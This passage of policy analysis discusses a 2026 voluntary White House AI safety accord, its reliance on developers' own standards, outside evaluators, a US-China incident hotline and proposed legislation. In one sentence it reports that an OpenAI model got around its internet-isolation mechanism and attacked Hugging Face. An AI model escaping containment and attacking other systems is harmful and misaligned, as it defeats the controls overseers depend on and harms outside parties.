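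The accord leaves the standards largely to each developer. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) quotes the signatories' statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". She also notes that they had already adopted several of the accord's practices, which don't always work. For instance, OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate its models from the internet, but the model that attacked Hugging Face got around it.

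The accord may have encouraged companies to accept outside evaluators. Anthropic mentioned the accord two weeks later when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI's agreements followed in November. But Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before it signed, so the accord can't have been its original reason.

Foreign governments gain little from this, because the accord covers only American companies and doesn't require them to tell anyone abroad when they change a rule. Amodei mentions that the White House has also taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might help Beijing learn about an accident at an American developer, but not about a developer's decision to loosen a threshold.

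According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself, but Trump has so far resisted calls for new safety rules. If Congress passed such legislation, a company could no longer drop those measures on its own, and rivals would instead have to worry about Congress repealing or weakening the law.
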